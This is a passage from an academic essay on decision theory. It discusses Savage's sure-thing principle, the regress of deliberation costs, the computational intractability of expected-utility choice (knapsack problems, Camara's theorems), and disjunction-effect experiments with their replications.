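If we may add effort to the consequences whenever someone violates P2, it is unclear what else we may add. We could write the name of the act into each consequence, so that getting 6 from one act would always be a different consequence from getting 6 from another. No two acts would then agree in any state, so nobody's choices among available acts could violate P2.

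The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the best-known apparent violation, which concerns a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 10 | Tickets 11 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| g | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| f′ | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| g′ | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer f to g but g′ to f′, although the two pairs differ only in what both options pay on the last ninety tickets. One explanation is that someone who took g and won nothing would regret giving up a certain million. If winning nothing with regret is a different consequence from winning nothing without it, these preferences don't violate P2. Bradley thinks this helps defend P2 as a rule of rationality, but makes it harder to test as a description of how people choose, since an experimenter can't see what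 the consequences are.

Broome raised a similar problem for transitivity in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle. But he says that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, the cycle disappears. Broome worries that we can remove any cycle this way, and transitivity would then place no constraint on preferences.

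Broome proposes two remedies. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives them no reason for a preference. Broome concludes that rationality must limit which preferences a person may have, as well as requiring them to be consistent. Bradley replies that a person's own values can supply the limits. For instance, someone who cares only about money and time is committed to indifference between outcomes that give her the same amounts of both.

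Effort passes Broome's test because having to think for an hour is a good reason to prefer "6 at once" to "6 after an hour's thought". The name of the act fails the test because it is not a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. Bradley's version gives the same result for most people, but it is harder to enforce against someone who claims to care about a new feature whenever we catch her in an inconsistency.

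The philosopher James Dreier also proposes asking whether Maurice's other preferences show that he really cares about the distinction, such as his preference between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". Mamou objects that Maurice can never face this choice, and that the answer would be neither necessary nor sufficient to justify the cycle. When the distinction concerns effort, we can offer people the relevant choice. If someone says that she turned down (9, 4, 6) to avoid two units of effort, we can see how long she spends considering such acts and what she would pay for someone else to analyse them.

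P2 still applies to acts that take the same effort. Our agent prefers (9, 4, 9) to (6, 6, 9), and each takes one unit of effort. If we change the shared payoff from 9 to 4, each act still takes one unit, so P2 requires her to prefer (9, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 4). If she doesn't, she violates P2 even when effort is part of the consequences.

### The regress

The redescribed table is itself something the agent has to work out. The argument for the regress that Savage suspected has five steps:

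1. Finding the best act takes effort, so an agent who counts all her costs must choose how to look for it.
2. Ways of looking differ in quality and cost, and finding the best one also takes effort.
3. Her reason for counting the first effort is equally a reason for counting the second.
4. She must therefore choose how to choose a way of looking, and then how to make that choice, without end.
5. Nobody can complete infinitely many choices before acting, so nobody can choose optimally with every cost counted.

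Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey of economic models of limited reasoning, writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem that also includes the cost of solving P. The regress is then P, F(P), F²(P) and so on. If an agent chooses X to maximise a payoff Π(X), and T hours of thought at a cost of C each lead her to the choice X(T), then F(P) is to choose T to maximise

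E[Π(X(T))] − CT.

Suppose that after T hours her choice will fall short of the best by 16/(1 + T) on average, and that each hour costs 1.

| Hours of thought | Expected shortfall | Cost of thinking | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 0 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 2 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 7.20 |

She should think for three hours, since a fourth would cost 1 and reduce the shortfall by only 0.8. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called such a solution "optimal imperfection" in 1964. But to find it, she must know how quickly thinking improves her choices. Conlisk asks why someone who cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which will often be more complicated. Adding the cost of solving F(P) gives a further problem, F²(P), so optimising over deliberation leads back into the regress.

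He considers whether people could learn the right amount of thought from experience. They would have to face a series of problems that never became easy and all had the same optimal amount of thought, and their habits would have to settle on that amount. He finds these conditions delicate. He advises economists to study P and F(P) and leave out the later problems, because those seem too convoluted to describe anything people do.

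The table partly supports this advice. If the agent guessed two or four hours instead of three, she would lose at most 0.33, which is less than she would lose by spending an hour choosing the number. But the stakes do not always shrink like this. In Halpern and Pass's primality example, nearly everything could depend on knowing which program to run. An agent can safely stop at F(P) if little depends on the next problem, but she may not know how much depends on it until she has thought about it.

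### Lipman's hierarchy

The economist Barton Lipman begins *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), his paper on the regress, with Savage's question of whether allowing for the cost of thinking would entail paradox, and argues that it need not. His agent can take $100 or a second payment, which we can suppose is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Lipman adds options and uncertainties in stages, roughly as follows.

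| Stage | New options | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | take the $100; take the second payment | whether the number is prime |
| 1 | test the number on a calculator; try an approximation | whether the calculator can do it, and how hard it will be |
| 2 | buy a book of algorithms; learn a programming language | whether the book or the language will help |

He looks for a stage at which this process closes, so that the agent's options would already include every way of reducing her uncertainty about those options.

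The finite stages are not enough in general. A procedure could use a computation from stage 0, then one from stage 1, then one from stage 2, and so on. It belongs to no finite stage because it uses computations from all of them, but it becomes available once all the finite stages exist. Lipman therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones and continues from there, labelling these later stages with infinite ordinal numbers.

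He proves that the process closes at a limit stage α (one with no stage immediately before it) if, for every procedure d available there,

cf(α) > max{ξ, #H_d}.

Here #H_d is the number of histories of computation that d could produce, and ξ limits how many parts of her uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The cofinality cf(α) is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier stages whose limit is α. Under this condition, every procedure uses too few computations for their stages to have α as their limit, so it was already available at some earlier stage, and stage α adds nothing new. Such an α always exists. The finite stages are enough if ξ is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and there is a fixed limit on the number of steps.

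The limit ξ is necessary because, without it, every set of states would have a computation that tests whether the true state is in that set. A set always has more subsets than members, so the agent would have more options than states, and the states could not represent her uncertainty about all of them.

Lipman answers the regress by denying that the agent goes through the stages. The modeller builds them to describe how the agent sees her options, and the agent picks the one that seems best to her. This removes the inconsistency from models in which a person with limited rationality uses the best procedure, because "best" now means best as she sees it. But by this standard someone who acts on her first idea has chosen optimally if acting at once seemed best to her, however wrong she was. Lipman also says that his proof does not show how to construct the final set of options or how a person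 comes to see them as she does. Like Ergin and Sarver's reply to the regress, his answer is for the modeller, and the agent with the 500-digit number still doesn't know whether to use the calculator.

### Leaving the choice to a designer

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer choose the machine's program. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would achieve a higher expected utility in the machine's environment. The time a program spends computing counts against it. The machine only runs the program, so it does not have to show that the program is the best one.

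The designer must still decide how long to look for a better program, so the regress now applies to her. But she may be able to spread the cost of her search over many decisions. When each analysis cost 2, the businessman's best policy gained 1 more than always analysing both cases. If discovering that policy takes effort worth 30, the search is worthwhile for a designer who can use it for more than 30 similar properties, but not for someone with only one to consider.

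The people who use a program may also have good reason not to look for a better one. Halpern and Pass describe a designer who publishes a program that anyone can use for free, while any alternative takes effort to find. If that effort would outweigh the gain from even the best alternative, a user should use the published program.

This answer can help an agent as well as her modeller, because people can act as their own designers. The businessman could work out a rule for analysing properties before he sees any of them, or adopt one that other investors have tested, and then he only has to follow it. The answer is less useful if the property is unlike any that he or anyone else has dealt with, because nobody has had a reason to find a good rule for it.

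In that case he has to begin with some thinking that he hasn't justified by calculation. Conlisk quotes the economist Leif Johansen, who wrote in 1977 that at some point a decision must rest on intuition. I don't think this makes the businessman irrational. The fourth step of the regress assumes that he must deliberate about every choice of how to think, but a choice can have a cost even if he didn't deliberate about it. He has only finitely many thoughts before he acts, so an observer could add up their costs and subtract the total from what he gained. Savage's formula can therefore include the whole cost of thinking when we use it to judge what he did, provided that we also allow for his uncertainty about his own calculations. But he can't use it to settle every question about how to think before he starts.

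## How much case analysis a decision requires

The businessman had only two cases to analyse, so the thinking he could not justify beforehand was short. The effort that Savage's formula leaves out hardly matters in a decision this small, but the numbers of cases and acts can both grow very quickly as a problem gets larger.

### Tractable problems and the knapsack

A problem is tractable if some method solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the instance's size n, such as n² or n³. A method that examines every subset of n things takes about 2ⁿ steps, which soon exceeds any polynomial as n grows. The table shows how long each number of steps takes at a million steps per second.

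| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 0.008 seconds | 1 second |
| 40 | 0.06 seconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.2 seconds | 37,000 years |

In the knapsack problem, a hiker wants the most valuable selection of items that stays within a weight limit. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items and a limit of 265.

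| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The items are in order of value per unit of weight, so an obvious plan is to pack them from the left. The first five weigh 223 and are worth 322, and none of the others fits in the remaining 42. The best selection is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Item 8 looks poor by itself and belongs in the knapsack only because of how its weight combines with theirs.

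The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and none exists if the conjecture P ≠ NP is true.

Some large knapsack problems are still easy to solve. Suppose there are 40 items with whole-number weights and a weight limit of 1,000. The hiker can make a table of the best value attainable under every limit from 0 to 1,000 and update it as he considers each item. He then computes about 40,000 entries instead of checking about a trillion subsets. The method fails only when the weights have so many digits that the table becomes too long.

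### Whether the difficulty makes the postulates implausible

Bossaerts and colleagues use such problems to argue against Savage's theory. To choose the best act every time, an agent has to find it, and many decisions, especially economic ones, contain a knapsack problem or are about as hard. For example, a shopper with a fixed budget may choose among thousands of goods. Bossaerts and colleagues think it unreasonable to suppose that people have a fast method that computer scientists have failed to find. They conclude that maximising subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations, and that P1, which requires a complete ranking, is therefore implausible.

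They overstate the work when they say that ranking all 1,024 subsets of ten goods could take 102,247,563 comparisons. That is the number of possible rankings of ten things, counting ties. An ordinary sorting method can rank 1,024 subsets with fewer than 10,000 comparisons. Their argument doesn't depend on the larger figure, since 40 goods have over a trillion subsets to rank.

Defenders of the theory often say that people only choose as if they maximised expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that if someone's choices always agreed with the formula, those choices would be solutions to the intractable problem, however the person arrived at them. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theory to describe behaviour, but it does not refute someone who uses the formula only as a standard for judging choices.

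Another defence is that people come close to the best act. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that for many problems even finding a guaranteed approximation is intractable. The knapsack problem is an exception, because filling in a table like the hiker's, with the values rounded, yields a selection worth at least 99% of the best in a polynomial number of steps.

Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that probabilities are a poor guide to this kind of uncertainty. Suppose there are ten tickets, one for each item, that pay $1 if the item belongs in the best knapsack. Savage's agent already knows which tickets pay, just as she knows the digits of π. Someone who doesn't know might give each item a probability of 1/2, try selections at random, and raise or lower the probabilities according to which items appear in the best selection so far. In their simulation, the probabilities are still rising and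 falling after 30 tries.

There are 82 selections to which nothing more can be added. If each is equally likely to come up, 30 tries have a 31% chance of including the best one, and a 95% chance takes about 245 tries. (Bossaerts and colleagues give 5% and about 400, which do not follow from a chance of 1 in 82.) Listing all 82 is quicker. This is a sound objection to solving puzzles by random trial, but Savage's postulates do not require the agent to think that way.

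### Many decisions at once

Camara proves a more exact result in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021). His agent makes n decisions at once, like an investor with many assets, and in each she picks one of k lotteries with known probabilities. She has no budget or weight limit, so she can choose any combination. A list of the lotteries has nk entries, but they combine into kⁿ possible acts. With 20 decisions between two lotteries each, 40 entries describe 1,048,576 acts.

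Camara calls her choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function u(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the result of the i-th decision. Her choices are tractable if a computer program could make them for every such menu in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the menu's description. He first assumes symmetry, meaning she does not care which decision a result comes from. For an investor, $5 from one asset is as good as $5 from another.

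Under these assumptions, and if P ≠ NP, her utility must be a sum of separate parts:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

(Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP.) She can then make each decision as though it were the only one, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, she must be risk-neutral. For example, her utility cannot be the square root or the logarithm of her total income, because maximising the expected value of either would be intractable.

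Suppose a woman can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She has to choose plan 1 or plan 2 from each of three growers, and there are four equally likely kinds of weather.

| Weather | Plans that deliver fruit |
|---|---|
| Hot | apple 1, orange 1 |
| Dry | apple 2, pear 1 |
| Wet | orange 2, pear 2 |
| Cold | apple 2, orange 2 |

Considered separately, apple 2 is better than apple 1 because it delivers in two kinds of weather instead of one, and orange 2 is better than orange 1 for the same reason. But if she chooses apple 2 and orange 2, she gets nothing in hot weather. With apple 1, orange 2 and pear 1, she gets fruit whatever the weather.

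Each row of the table is an either-or condition on her choices. The hot-weather row, for instance, is satisfied if she chose apple 1 or orange 1. Her best combination satisfies as many conditions as possible. With many growers and many kinds of weather, finding it is a well-known NP-hard problem. Camara proves a similar result for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate parts. If any two decisions interact, symmetry makes every pair interact, and he can construct a menu whose best combination solves an NP-hard problem of this kind.

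The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so the agent does not have to form them. An earlier version, *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), concerns Savage's subjective expected utility. In its example, an insurer must accept or reject contracts from n clients, and the insurer's utility is the logarithm of a constant plus the total payments. The insurer cannot judge the contracts separately, because one summer of wildfires could bring many claims at once.

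Even without symmetry, decisions can interact to some extent without requiring a person to evaluate every plan. Suppose someone chooses among five cities and makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about what to buy. How much she values each item, such as snow boots, depends on the city but not on what else she buys. There are 5 × 2²⁰, or about 5.2 million, complete plans. She can instead evaluate both options for each item separately in each city, which takes 5 × 20 × 2 = 200 evaluations, and then compare the best results for the five cities.

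Camara uses a diagram to describe exactly how much interaction between decisions an agent can handle. Two decisions are linked if utility cannot be written as the sum of one part that does not depend on the first and another that does not depend on the second. The diagram's Hadwiger number is the largest number of connected groups into which the decisions can be divided, leaving some out if necessary, so that every group has a link to every other. Under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, rational choices are tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This limit allows a few decisions to interact with many others, or many small clusters of interacting decisions, but not a large set in which every decision interacts with every other.

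### When a limited agent does better by looking irrational

An agent whose true utility function is intractable could maximise a simpler one. Her choices would then satisfy the expected-utility postulates, but Camara shows that she might do very badly as measured by her true utility function.

Suppose she makes 98 decisions, there are 100 equally likely states, and her utility is the square root of her total income. Each time, she can take a common voucher or a special one. All the common vouchers pay 1 in the same two states. Each special voucher pays 1 in only one state, where no other voucher pays.

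| Way of choosing | What she receives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Common voucher every time | 98 in two states | 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20 |
| Special voucher every time | 1 in 98 states | 0.98 |
| One common voucher, then 97 special ones | 1 in 99 states | 0.99 |

If she treats the decisions separately, she always takes the common voucher, since it pays in twice as many states. She ends up with a fifth of what she could have had. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, she would get about 2%. A tractable and consistent agent may account for some interactions, but Camara proves that she must treat many decisions as unconnected, and he builds the bad menu from those decisions. For this utility function and many others, no such agent can guarantee herself any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of decisions grows.

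A simple procedure does much better. She makes the decisions in order, each time choosing the option that adds the most expected utility to her earlier choices, as if all later decisions would yield nothing. Here she takes one common voucher and then 97 special ones, which is the best combination. Camara shows that this procedure guarantees at least half of the maximum expected utility whenever more income never makes her worse off and extra income matters less the more she has. But because earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones, no continuous utility function fits the resulting choices across all menus, so she looks irrational to an observer.

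Camara describes an agent who works out the choice each of the two procedures gives, compares the results by her true utility function, and takes the better one. She never does worse than the consistent agent and sometimes does much better, which answers the objection that the bad menus are contrived and that the consistent agent might do better on ordinary ones. Her choices remain tractable, but they still violate the postulates because the procedure she follows depends on the menu.

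An agent who cannot maximise the right utility function may have to give up some consistency to get more of what she wants. This is a stronger reason for weakening Savage's postulates than the difficulty of satisfying them, because they are easy to satisfy with the wrong utility function.

### How much separability and sampling save

Having many states is often less of a problem than having many acts. Suppose a trader has 20 market stalls, and each will have either a good day or a bad one. There are 1,048,576 states. If her utility is the sum of a separate amount for each stall, then the expected utility of opening them all is

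Σ [P(stall i has a good day) × uᵢ(good) + P(stall i has a bad day) × uᵢ(bad)],

which has 40 terms. She therefore makes 40 evaluations instead of working through 1,048,576 cases. The stalls' fortunes may even depend on one another, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If she can also decide separately whether to open each stall, she doesn't need to compare all 1,048,576 combinations of open and closed stalls.

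The reduction in cases disappears if her utility depends on how the stalls do in combination. If bad days at more than 12 of them would bankrupt her, for example, she needs to know how probable that is. She could estimate the act's expected utility by drawing states at random according to her probabilities and averaging the act's utility in them, which is still case analysis, but of only a sample of the cases.

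If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that her average is within ε of the true expected utility with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of sampled states is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005, or about 738 states. The formula does not depend on the total number of states, so 738 are enough whether there are a million or a trillion.

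That many states is enough to estimate the expected utility of one act. If she wants all her estimates to be this accurate at once, she needs somewhat more states, but she also has to evaluate every act in each of them.

| Acts | Sampled states | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 3,511 | 3.7 billion |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 6,283 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

Sampling makes each act easy to assess but doesn't show which of a trillion acts to assess, so Camara's theorem still applies.

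Sampling also works badly when an act has a rare, very large gain or loss. Suppose a homeowner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a $1 million house to fire, so her expected loss is $100. A sample of 738 states has a 93% chance of containing no fire, in which case her estimated loss is zero. If the sample contains one fire, the estimate is about $1,355. Both estimates satisfy the guarantee, because an error of 0.05 on a scale of $1 million is $50,000. To come within $50, she would need to sample roughly 150,000 states. If she has thought of the possibility of fire, she can do far better by treating it as a separate case and multiplying its probability by the loss.

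### Working out what the evidence means

So far the agent has known her probabilities or been able to sample from them. After an observation, she may have to calculate new ones. In one of Bossaerts and colleagues' examples, this is easy. Ten securities will each pay $1 or nothing, with equal probability. The investor sees 30 signals about each security, and each signal is right with probability 0.7. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible records of signals, but the investor only has to count the positive ones for each security. If 21 of a security's 30 signals are positive, that is 12 more than the negative ones, and the odds that the security pays are (0.7/0.3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1.

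The calculation is short because the securities are independent and each signal concerns only one of them. A Bayesian network can represent more complicated connections. It is a diagram showing which uncertain matters directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each. If 20 yes-or-no matters each depend directly on at most two others, 80 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of all 1,048,576 states.

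But a short description doesn't always make the probabilities easy to calculate. Bossaerts and colleagues cite proofs that the calculation is NP-hard in general, even if an approximate answer will do. For example, some of the matters might be coin tosses, and another might hold only if the tosses satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "the first is heads, or the fourth is tails, or the ninth is heads". Its probability is above zero only if some sequence of tosses satisfies the whole list, and finding out whether such a sequence exists is NP-hard. Estimating the probability to within 10% of its true value is also NP-hard, because the estimate would be zero only if the true value were zero.

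Sampling can keep the absolute error small, but this helps less once the agent has learned something unexpected. If her evidence had a probability of one in a million, only about one sampled state in a million is consistent with it, so she would have to draw about 738 million states to get 738 she can use.

Liu's investor, who knows how a company produces its accounts but not how probable they are in each state, has the same difficulty. Liu also asks whether settling for an approximately best choice helps. Suppose buying the shares is worth 10 if the company is sound and 2 if it is not, while a savings account is worth 5 either way. If she ignores the accounts and always chooses savings, her expected payoff is at least half of the best available, whatever the accounts contain. Liu's theorem shows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 51% of the best after every possible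 set of accounts, even when only two sets are possible.

One might require good results only on average, in which case she could misread a few unusual accounts. If the company is equally likely to be sound or not, always buying yields 6 on average, while perfect knowledge would yield 7.5. By always buying, she therefore gets at least 80% of what a perfect reader of the accounts would. Under a similar conjecture, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 80% for every way of producing accounts.

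It becomes possible if the accounts can take only a limited number of forms. If the company publishes one of 20 grades, she can simulate the process many times and see which act does best after each grade. If it publishes a long document, the simulations may never reproduce the document she received.

Camara imagines a holding company exploiting this by saying its profits will be high if a travelling salesman has a route of a certain length. An investor would have to solve another NP-hard problem to learn what the offer is worth. Camara's own theorem assumes plainly described options, so the difficulty there comes entirely from the number of combinations.

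### What worst-case hardness does not establish

A problem can be intractable even if almost every instance people meet is easy, because a problem is tractable only if some method solves every instance quickly. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may never encounter the worst cases. For several NP-hard problems, the hardest instances tend to lie within a narrow range of certain characteristics. Little is known about whether everyday decisions fall within that range, although many of the real-world instances researchers have studied are hard. This evidence supports the claim that some important decisions are intractable, but not that most are.

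Camara's theorem concerns a method for all menus, so it doesn't show that any particular menu is difficult. He points out that a program could store the best choice for one menu and produce it at once. The terms "tractable" and "intractable", in this sense, therefore don't apply to the businessman's decision about a single property.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers the objection about worst cases by considering a method that takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. Someone could stop after a minute and settle for a worse option if the method has not finished. He agrees that this may be perfectly reasonable, but it does not meet the usual definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. He therefore thinks critics should change that definition instead of the definition of tractability. Counting the time and effort of thinking as part of the decision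 already changes it, and stopping after a minute can then be the best policy, as stopping before the deadline was in Halpern and Pass's primality example.

Intractability also does not show that a standard is wrong. Savage compared his theory to logic, which requires a person's beliefs to be consistent. Checking a long list of beliefs for consistency can be the same problem as in the coin-toss example, which is to determine whether anything satisfies every condition on a list. That problem is NP-hard, yet few people would conclude that contradictory beliefs are acceptable. If difficulty alone refuted P1 and P2, it would also refute the rule against contradiction.

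## What people do when cases must be worked out

Difficulty may explain why people hold contradictory beliefs, even if it does not excuse them. Similarly, someone may violate the sure-thing principle because she has not worked out what she would want in each case. Or she may have worked it out and still prefer something else. Her choice is then a matter of taste, which no theory about the effort of thinking will explain. Several experiments bear on which is more common.

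### A holiday after an exam

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a very cheap five-day holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but they could pay a non-refundable $5 to extend it by a day. One group read that they had passed, and another that they had failed and would have to retake the exam after the holidays. A third group read that the result would come out the day after the original deadline, so they could know it before deciding only if they paid the fee. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) give the results in *Reason-based choice*.

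| Choice | Passed (67 students) | Failed (67 students) | Result unknown (66 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Do not buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

More than half the students bought the holiday if they knew they had passed, and more than half if they knew they had failed, but fewer than a third bought it if they didn't know the result. Tversky and Shafir call this a disjunction effect. In their explanation, a student who has passed wants a reward and a student who has failed wants consolation, but a student who doesn't know the result has no definite reason to go. They suggest that people facing uncertainty are often "reluctant to think through the implications of each outcome".

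Under Savage's formula, a student who would go to Hawaii whatever the result gains nothing by paying $5 to learn the result before deciding. But waiting saves her from considering one of the two cases, as it did for the diner who put off planning until after the coin toss. The fee would be worth paying if avoiding that work were worth more than $5 to her. Five dollars is a lot to pay to avoid a few moments' thought, although thinking about failure may be unpleasant as well as laborious.

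A student who would go only if she passed has an ordinary reason to wait. To estimate how many students this described, another 123 were asked whether they would buy the holiday if they passed and if they failed. Two thirds gave the same answer for both. This suggests that only about a third had an ordinary reason to wait, yet 61% of the students who didn't know their result paid to do so. However, about 30% of those who already knew their result also paid the $5. If the students who would pay even when they knew their result are mostly not the ones whose choice depends on it, the two groups together could account for the whole 61%. So the study makes violations of the sure-thing principle likely but does not prove that any occurred.

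### The repeated gamble

Tversky and Shafir also asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. The students first read that they had won, and 69% accepted the second gamble. A week later they read that they had lost, and 59% accepted. Ten days after that, they read that they would not learn the outcome of the first gamble until they had decided, and 36% accepted.

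Forty students accepted after a win and also after a loss, but 26 of them refused when they did not know the outcome. Four others refused after a win and after a loss but accepted when they did not know the outcome. As Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) point out in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, the answers of 30 of the 98 students therefore violate the sure-thing principle.

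But we would expect the same numbers if each student's three answers were independent. Multiplying the three shares predicts that 26 students would accept twice and then refuse, and that four would refuse twice and then accept. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, argue that such choices are partly random, so one set of answers can't show whether a particular person violates the principle. Randomness does not explain why the share of acceptances fell to 36%, though.

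Shafir and colleagues explain this pattern by the students' reasons for accepting the second gamble. After winning $200, a student can lose the second gamble and still be ahead. After losing $100, she has a chance to recover her loss. If she doesn't know what happened, she doesn't know which reason applies. To test this explanation, the experimenters added $400 to both outcomes of the first gamble, so that the student had won either $600 or $300, and gave the problem to 171 people in three groups. People accepted the second gamble at similar rates whether they had won $600 (75%), had won $300 (69%), or didn't know which they had won (73%). Uncertainty about the first outcome was therefore not enough to put people off. This result also fits the view that considering cases is costly, because a single argument (that she can't end up losing) now covers both cases.

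It also fits an explanation by taste. In the original problem, a student who doesn't know the outcome and refuses the second gamble has an even chance of finishing $200 up or $100 down. If she accepts, she has a 1 in 4 chance of finishing $400 up, a 1 in 2 chance of finishing $100 up, and a 1 in 4 chance of finishing $200 down. She may dislike the possible $200 loss enough to refuse, even though she would accept if she knew she had won and also if she knew she had lost. This combination of preferences violates P2, as do the common choices in Allais's example, but she may still have considered every case. Once everyone has $400 more, nobody can finish with a loss, so this dislike no longer affects the choice.

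### What the shares of a group can show

In many of these studies, different people answer each version of the question. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens work out what the sure-thing principle implies for such data. Let x₁ be the share of people who would act if they knew that an event holds, x₂ the share who would act if they knew that it does not, and x the share who would act without knowing. At least x₁ + x₂ − 1 of the population must be willing to act in both cases, and under the principle all of these people also act without knowing. Applying the same argument to those who would not act gives

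x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ x ≤ x₁ + x₂.

When Tversky and Shafir offered the repeated gamble to separate groups, 69% accepted after a win, 57% after a loss, and 38% without knowing whether they had won or lost. The sure-thing principle requires only that the last figure be at least 26%, so these results are consistent with everyone obeying it.

The test gives a different result for a prisoner's dilemma experiment. In this game, each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which 80 people played a series of such games for real payoffs. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know. The last figure should be no more than 19% according to the formula.

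Even this does not show that the players had trouble working through the cases. The sure-thing principle assumes that a person's act has no bearing on which case holds. A player who treats her cooperation as a sign that the other player will cooperate has a reason to cooperate, but loses it once she knows what the other player did.

### Replications

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) repeated the gambling study in *The Disjunction Effect* and, according to Broekaert and colleagues, found no significant effect in any version. They tried the original amounts converted to Austrian shillings, smaller amounts and real money. When the same 35 people answered all three questions, about 80% accepted the gamble after a win, 37% after a loss and 43% without knowing the outcome. Most of them did not want to gamble again after losing, so the sure-thing principle did not commit them to anything in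 the unknown case.

Lambdin and Burdsal argued in 2007 that only people who accept in both known cases can test the principle. The table applies this restriction to the answers that Broekaert and colleagues collected from several studies.

| Study | Participants | Accepted in both known cases | Share of these who refused without knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 41% | 65% |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 37% | 23% |
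| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 38% | 43% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known cases first | 407 | 45% | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown case first | 415 | 39% | 17% |

The rate in the original study is far above the others. The last two rows come from an online experiment with 1,119 people, in which Broekaert and colleagues found a disjunction effect only among the more risk-averse participants, and only when the known cases came first. In that order, these participants gambled less in the unknown case than in either known one. When the unknown case came first, they gambled more in it than in either known one. Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence that anyone violated the sure-thing principle itself.

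The effect of order is hard to reconcile with the view that people neglect the cases. People who had just decided what to do after a win and after a loss had already considered both cases, yet this was the order in which gambling fell. Tversky and Shafir had reported the opposite, that people satisfy the principle once they know what they prefer in each case.

The result for the holiday problem has replicated better. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both original studies online with 890 people. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which is 0 if people's choices are unrelated to what they know about the outcome and 1 if the two are perfectly related.

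| Problem | Original study | Replication | 95% confidence interval of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Repeated gamble | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.20 |

The results were very similar when the same people answered every version. So the remaining effect is the one found when people can pay to put off a decision. A cost of thinking would be most likely to appear there, but as the diner's example showed, people can prefer to wait for other reasons.

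### The same problem in a different form

Experimenters can separate reasoning from taste more directly by keeping the options and payoffs fixed and changing only their presentation. Psychologists and economists use the term contingent thinking for reasoning about what to do in cases not known to hold. In their survey *Cognitive Limitations*, Niederle and Vespa (2023) say that contingent thinking has failed when someone chooses well with a presentation that directs her to the relevant cases, but badly without one.

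Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), apply this idea to several classic anomalies, including overbidding in auctions and Ellsberg's urns. In each problem, the subject's choice affects what she receives in some states but not in others. She faces the problem once in its standard form and once in a "contingent" form that focuses her on the states where her choice matters. In a contingent form of Allais's example, she would be told that both options give the same prize if the ticket's number is above 10, and would choose between them for the case where it is 10 or below. Under P2, she should choose the same way in both forms. Esponda and Vespa find that people often choose differently, and that these differences account for a large part of the anomalies.

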